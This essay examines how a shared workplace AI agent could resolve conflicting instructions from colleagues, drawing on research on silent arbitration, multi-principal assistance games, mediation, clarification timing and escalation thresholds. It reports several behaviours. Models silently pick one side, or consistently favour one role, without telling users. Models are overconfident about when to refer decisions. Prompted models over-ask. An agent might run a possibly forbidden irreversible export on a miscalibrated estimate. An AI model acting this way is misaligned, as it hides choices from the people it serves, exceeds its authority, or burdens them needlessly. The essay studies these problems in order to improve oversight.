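The argument for letting the agent settle clashes itself is that most are too small to justify a meeting. If Ana prefers blue charts and Ben prefers green, asking them may be more disruptive than a wrong guess. Anthropic describes an engineering leader who coached his agents to treat human attention as a scarce resource and to limit how many things each person sees at once. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects. The same reasoning applies to clashes between colleagues, though neither company was writing about them. Yang and colleagues argue that a shared agent needs an explicit arbitration rule, so they accept that it will settle some conflicts itself.

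He et al. want a model that finds contradictory requirements to say so and ask, so that the user controls how to resolve them. Their tests had only one user, and the argument is stronger with several. Ben can more easily accept losing to a colleague who had the right to decide than to a guess by software. Ana and Ben may also know things the agent doesn't, such as that the customer has postponed Friday's meeting. And if the agent picks the demo and the customer complains about the missing report, Ana would want to question the decision, but nobody on the team will have made it.

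The two positions are closer than they sound. At first, the leader in Anthropic's example had people review every decision his agents made and mark the ones that needed human input. The team then taught the agents to raise such decisions themselves, so that a person always handled the hard tradeoffs. The remaining dispute is over which clashes count as hard and whether the agent can recognize them.

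### Models often choose without saying so

ConInstruct, a test of contradictory instructions by He and colleagues, shows that models rarely refer a conflict to people unless prompted. The researchers had GPT-4o add six kinds of requirement, such as length, format and tone, to simple instructions and then write new requirements that contradicted them. They created 864 test cases by adding one contradiction at a time to the end of an instruction. In one example, an email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

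Models that detect most conflicts when asked often don't mention them while working. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned them most often, asked the user what to do in only 36% of cases and openly made its own choice in another 9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned conflicts in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and in 64% with five or six. This is a problem for teams, because their threads are more likely to contain one disagreement than six.

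Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, tested something closer to a clash between equals. They gave five small and mid-size models two opposing roles in one prompt, such as a buyer and a seller, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of replies when asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but stated it in 22% of answers when responding to ordinary questions in both roles. Another 36% of those answers mentioned some tension, and 42% mentioned neither conflict nor tension.

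About 45% of the answers took one side, 30% offered a compromise and 23% answered for each role separately. Of the compromises, 35% still leaned towards one role. The answers could also favour the same role consistently. In the buyer–seller prompts, 48% of all answers sided with the buyer and 14% with the seller. If an agent had a similar lean towards customer reports, Ben's demos would lose most weeks, and he might think it was bad luck.

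These percentages may not apply to a team, because a language model graded the answers and two roles in a prompt are not two colleagues. Still, naming each role in its own sentence made separate answers more common, and blending the roles' traits into one description made one-sided answers more common. This is another reason for software that combines messages to keep each colleague's request under that colleague's name.

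### Combining what everyone wants

An agent that arbitrates could try to learn what each person wants and then do what is best for the group. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study this idea mathematically. In their model, each of N people has a private payoff Rᵢ, which the agent doesn't know. The agent watches what people do, infers their payoffs, and looks for the course of action τ that maximizes

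W(R₁(τ), R₂(τ), …, R_N(τ))

where W combines the payoffs, usually by adding them up. With one person, the model is a cooperative game, because she and the agent want the same thing. With several, each person can gain by misleading the agent.

Suppose the agent spends the average of the hours that Ana and Ben request for the demo. Ana asks for two, and Ben wants six. If he asks for six, he gets four, so he asks for ten and gets six. Fickinger and colleagues tested the same tactic on a simulated robot that moved around a small grid and learned from two people's demonstrations. A program searched for the demonstration that would serve the second person best. This was an honest one when the two people wanted similar things, but when they wanted different things, the program found a misleading demonstration that served that person better.

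In a December 2020 follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues give a real example of exaggeration. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016, and within a day pranksters had used extreme messages to make it post racist comments.

No formula removes the problem entirely. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to methods in which each person has a best strategy whatever the others do. If such a method doesn't use chance, and the demonstrations matter little to the people giving them, it must either limit the result to two options or let one person decide.

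When colleagues settle a clash by vote, a voter can sometimes do better by voting against her favorite. Suppose Ana and two colleagues vote on three uses of the agent's time, with ties broken at random. Ana values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If her colleagues vote for her second and third choices, voting for her favorite creates a three-way tie, worth an average of (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33, to her. Voting for her second choice makes it win, which is worth 0.4. If each person's values add up to 1, a third of all possible sets of values give a voter in Ana's position this reason to vote against her favorite.

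The December paper's remedy is to make people bear the consequences of their own choices. Suppose Ana also spends some time on whatever she votes for and gets its value from that work. A vote for her favorite is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and a vote for her second choice 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80, so she votes honestly. The share of values at which she is tempted to vote dishonestly falls from a third to a ninth. In a chat channel, however, Ben can type "urgent" without any consequence to himself. A team could partly restore the consequences by charging each request to the requester's own share of the agent's budget.

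Honest requests aren't enough either, because they reveal people's first choices but not their second. In the brand manager's case, marketing asks for the campaign and finance for the forecast, so an agent that sees only these requests never learns that corrected sales figures would serve both better. Fickinger and colleagues prove that watching one person's choices can be enough to serve that person well, but that with several people the losses can keep growing. They suggest drawing out second choices by refusing to carry out the same choice twice for the same person, though an agent in a channel could ask people for their second choices directly.

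Combining preferences also differs from obeying an organization's authority. In an assistance game, everyone's payoff counts, and stronger wishes count for more. At work, Ana's authority over her report doesn't depend on how strongly she feels about it, and Chen's order to stop exports would hold even if an export pleased ten people. It is normal in a company for one person to decide, as long as each person decides only about certain subjects, though voting theorists call this dictatorship and treat it as a defect. Gibbard's theorem counts in favor of the arrangement, because if Ana alone decides about the report, Ben gains nothing by exaggerating how much he needs the demo. Combining preferences therefore suits questions that nobody in particular has the right to decide.

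### Helping colleagues agree

An agent can also mediate, which means helping people reach their own agreement. In the best-known experiment, a language model wrote statements for small groups of British participants who disagreed about public policy (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). The participants preferred its statements to ones by human mediators, and their views moved closer together. But they only had to endorse a statement, whereas Ana and Ben would have to give something up, and one of them may have the right to refuse.

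As Yang and colleagues point out, a workplace mediator may also know more than any one colleague. It must then decide what it may reveal. Suppose Ana has told the agent in a direct message that the customer is about to leave. Knowing this might persuade Ben to wait, but the agent shouldn't pass it on without asking Ana first.

Claude may already do some mediating in Slack. In a June 2026 Hacker News thread about the announcement of Claude Tag, a reader asked whether a coworker's reply could derail work that someone else had started. A commenter called stevenpetryk, who wrote as "we" and was apparently on Anthropic's staff, replied that Anthropic signals to Claude who started a conversation and who joined later. The commenter added that when people disagree about an approach, "Claude patiently waits for a resolution while correcting any misunderstandings".

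The comment in adocomplete's thread comes without data, so it is unclear how many disagreements it was based on or how long Claude waited. The comment also covers only open disagreements. If Ben writes "drop the report" before Ana has looked at the channel, Claude has one new instruction and no objection to it. According to Anthropic's own guide, anyone in the channel can redirect a running task.

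### Do agents ask at the right moment?

Several experiments from 2026 tested when agents ask for clarification. They used incomplete instructions from one person, so they show how well agents ask, but not how agents handle two people who disagree.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a detail from each task and supplied it at a fixed point during the work. The table shows results for one set of tasks, in which agents used various software tools. Each figure is the share of tasks with at least one success in three attempts.

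| Missing detail | Known from the start | Supplied 10% of the way through | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Which data to use | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

By the halfway point of a task, a correction to the goal was almost worthless, and late information about the data may have done more harm than none. A missing rule or limit stayed useful for longer. In code repair tasks, supplying one 90% of the way through still gave a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 if the agent never learned it. All these results come from small samples, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, they imply that an agent should find out at once whether Ana still wants the report, while an answer from Chen about a limit on exports could help even late in the work.

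The agents didn't time their own questions well. Over 100 sessions per model with incomplete tasks, GPT-5.2 asked something in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through, and Claude's came 50% of the way through. All three models have successors, which may do better.

The agent's questions can also be poor. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't bring out the missing information. To fix this, they reward a model in training according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) reports that extended reasoning helps models write code but doesn't reliably help them ask about unclear requirements, so a more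 capable model may not ask better questions.

### When is a question worth its cost?

A simple test, offered here as an illustration, is to refer a clash when

p × C > A

where p is the chance that the agent's preferred choice is wrong, C is the cost of that mistake, and A is the cost of asking, including the delay. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove an equivalent rule for an agent that knows its own accuracy. The agent should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − A/C. If a mistake costs four times as much as a question, the agent needs to be at least 75% sure.

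The test applies only to choices that the team's rules leave to the agent. If Ana's report were nearly worthless, cancelling it might pass the test, but the agent would still have no right to do so.

Suppose Ana and Ben both use the report and both have the authority to decide its layout. Ana wants it sorted by region, and Ben wants it sorted by revenue. In a separate case, Chen has written "stop all data exports", and the agent is 95% sure that Chen meant only exports to one supplier, which would leave Ana's export unaffected. The figures below are invented.

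| | Sort the report by region | Run Ana's export |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is wrong | 30% | 5% |
| Cost of the mistake | 5 minutes to sort it again | 12,000 minutes (200 hours) to deal with a leak |
| Expected cost of choosing | 1.5 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Cost of asking and delay | 3 minutes | 125 minutes |
| Result | Choose, and tell both | Refer to Chen |

The agent should choose the layout itself and ask about the export, even though it is far less sure about the layout. It would need to be about 99% sure to run the export without asking. Asking also holds up less work if the agent pauses only the export.

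*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) adds that the person who answers may also be wrong. If r is the chance of that, and the agent would follow the answer, asking pays when

(p − r) × C > A

If Chen is reading messages in a taxi and would answer wrongly 4% of the time, asking prevents only 0.01 × 12,000 = 120 minutes of expected loss, just less than the time asking takes. Under the test, the agent should now run the export, which would be a reckless conclusion from such rough numbers. The test leads there because it compares only two options, but the agent could also hold the export until Chen has time to read the question properly.

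A fixed rule for irreversible actions avoids this problem. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent must escalate if its confidence is too low, the action would exceed its budget, or the action is irreversible. Any one of these is enough, so the agent could not run the export by itself, however confident it was. But every outgoing email also counts as irreversible, and a team might want to exempt the harmless ones.

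### Where the test goes wrong

**Deadlock.** Ana and Ben may each answer "mine first", or Chen may be away until Monday, so the agent should give its question a deadline and a default, such as "If I hear nothing by three, I'll start with the report." The team should be able to undo the default, so the agent should never release the export just because nobody replied. Starting with the report also gives Ana a reason not to answer, because she wins if nobody does. Splitting the budget between Ana and Ben, or alternating between them each week, would weaken that incentive. If they answer and still disagree, the agent should take the question to Chen once and not keep asking them.

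If every objection pauses the work, Ben can delay Ana's report by objecting again. He can also raise C by predicting disaster, much as he asked for ten hours when he wanted six. So the agent should check whether the objector has any say over the task before it runs the test. If Ben has none, it can pass his objection to Ana and keep working, unless he raises a fact worth checking before an irreversible step. The agent shouldn't pause again if he repeats an objection without new facts.

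**Telling a model to ask about conflicts can make it ask too often.** He and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to look for conflicts and ask about them. GPT-4o then asked in 96% of cases with one conflict, up from 1%, but also in 40% of cases with none. At those rates, if 10 of 100 requests contained a conflict, GPT-4o would ask about 9.6 of them on average and 36 of the other 90, so nearly four in five of its questions would be needless. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked in fewer of the cases without a conflict (22%) but missed more conflicts (16%).

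*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in software tasks, performance often levels off or declines as agents ask more questions, while the burden on users grows. Anthropic's engineering leader had his agents batch their questions so that a person could answer them all in one pass. Batching reduces the time a person spends on each question, but it delays answers to the earliest ones, so it is poorly suited to questions about the goal.

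**Misjudged uncertainty.** The test depends on p, and models estimate their own reliability badly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and let them act on their own prediction or refer the decision to a person. They also told the models how accurate such predictions tend to be. GPT-5-mini referred half of its decisions when that accuracy was about 53%, whereas the smaller GPT-5-nano still referred half at 91%. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure and inferred the models' own estimates of it, the models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and situation.

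Some models decide better when they are told how bad a wrong answer is compared with a referral. After the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad and let it reason for longer, its share of correct decisions about when to refer rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. They also trained a small Qwen model on worked examples of the calculation, and its decisions were almost perfect as long as the prompt stated the accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%.

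Nobody can give Ana's agent such a figure for a new dispute. If the real chance that Chen's order covers her export is 5% and the agent puts it at 0.5%, it will expect a loss of 60 minutes, compare that with the 125 minutes that asking would take, and run the export. For reversible choices, a team can replace the guess with a record of how often people overturn the agent's decisions. That rate is a rough estimate of p, though it will be too low if the agent doesn't tell people about those decisions.
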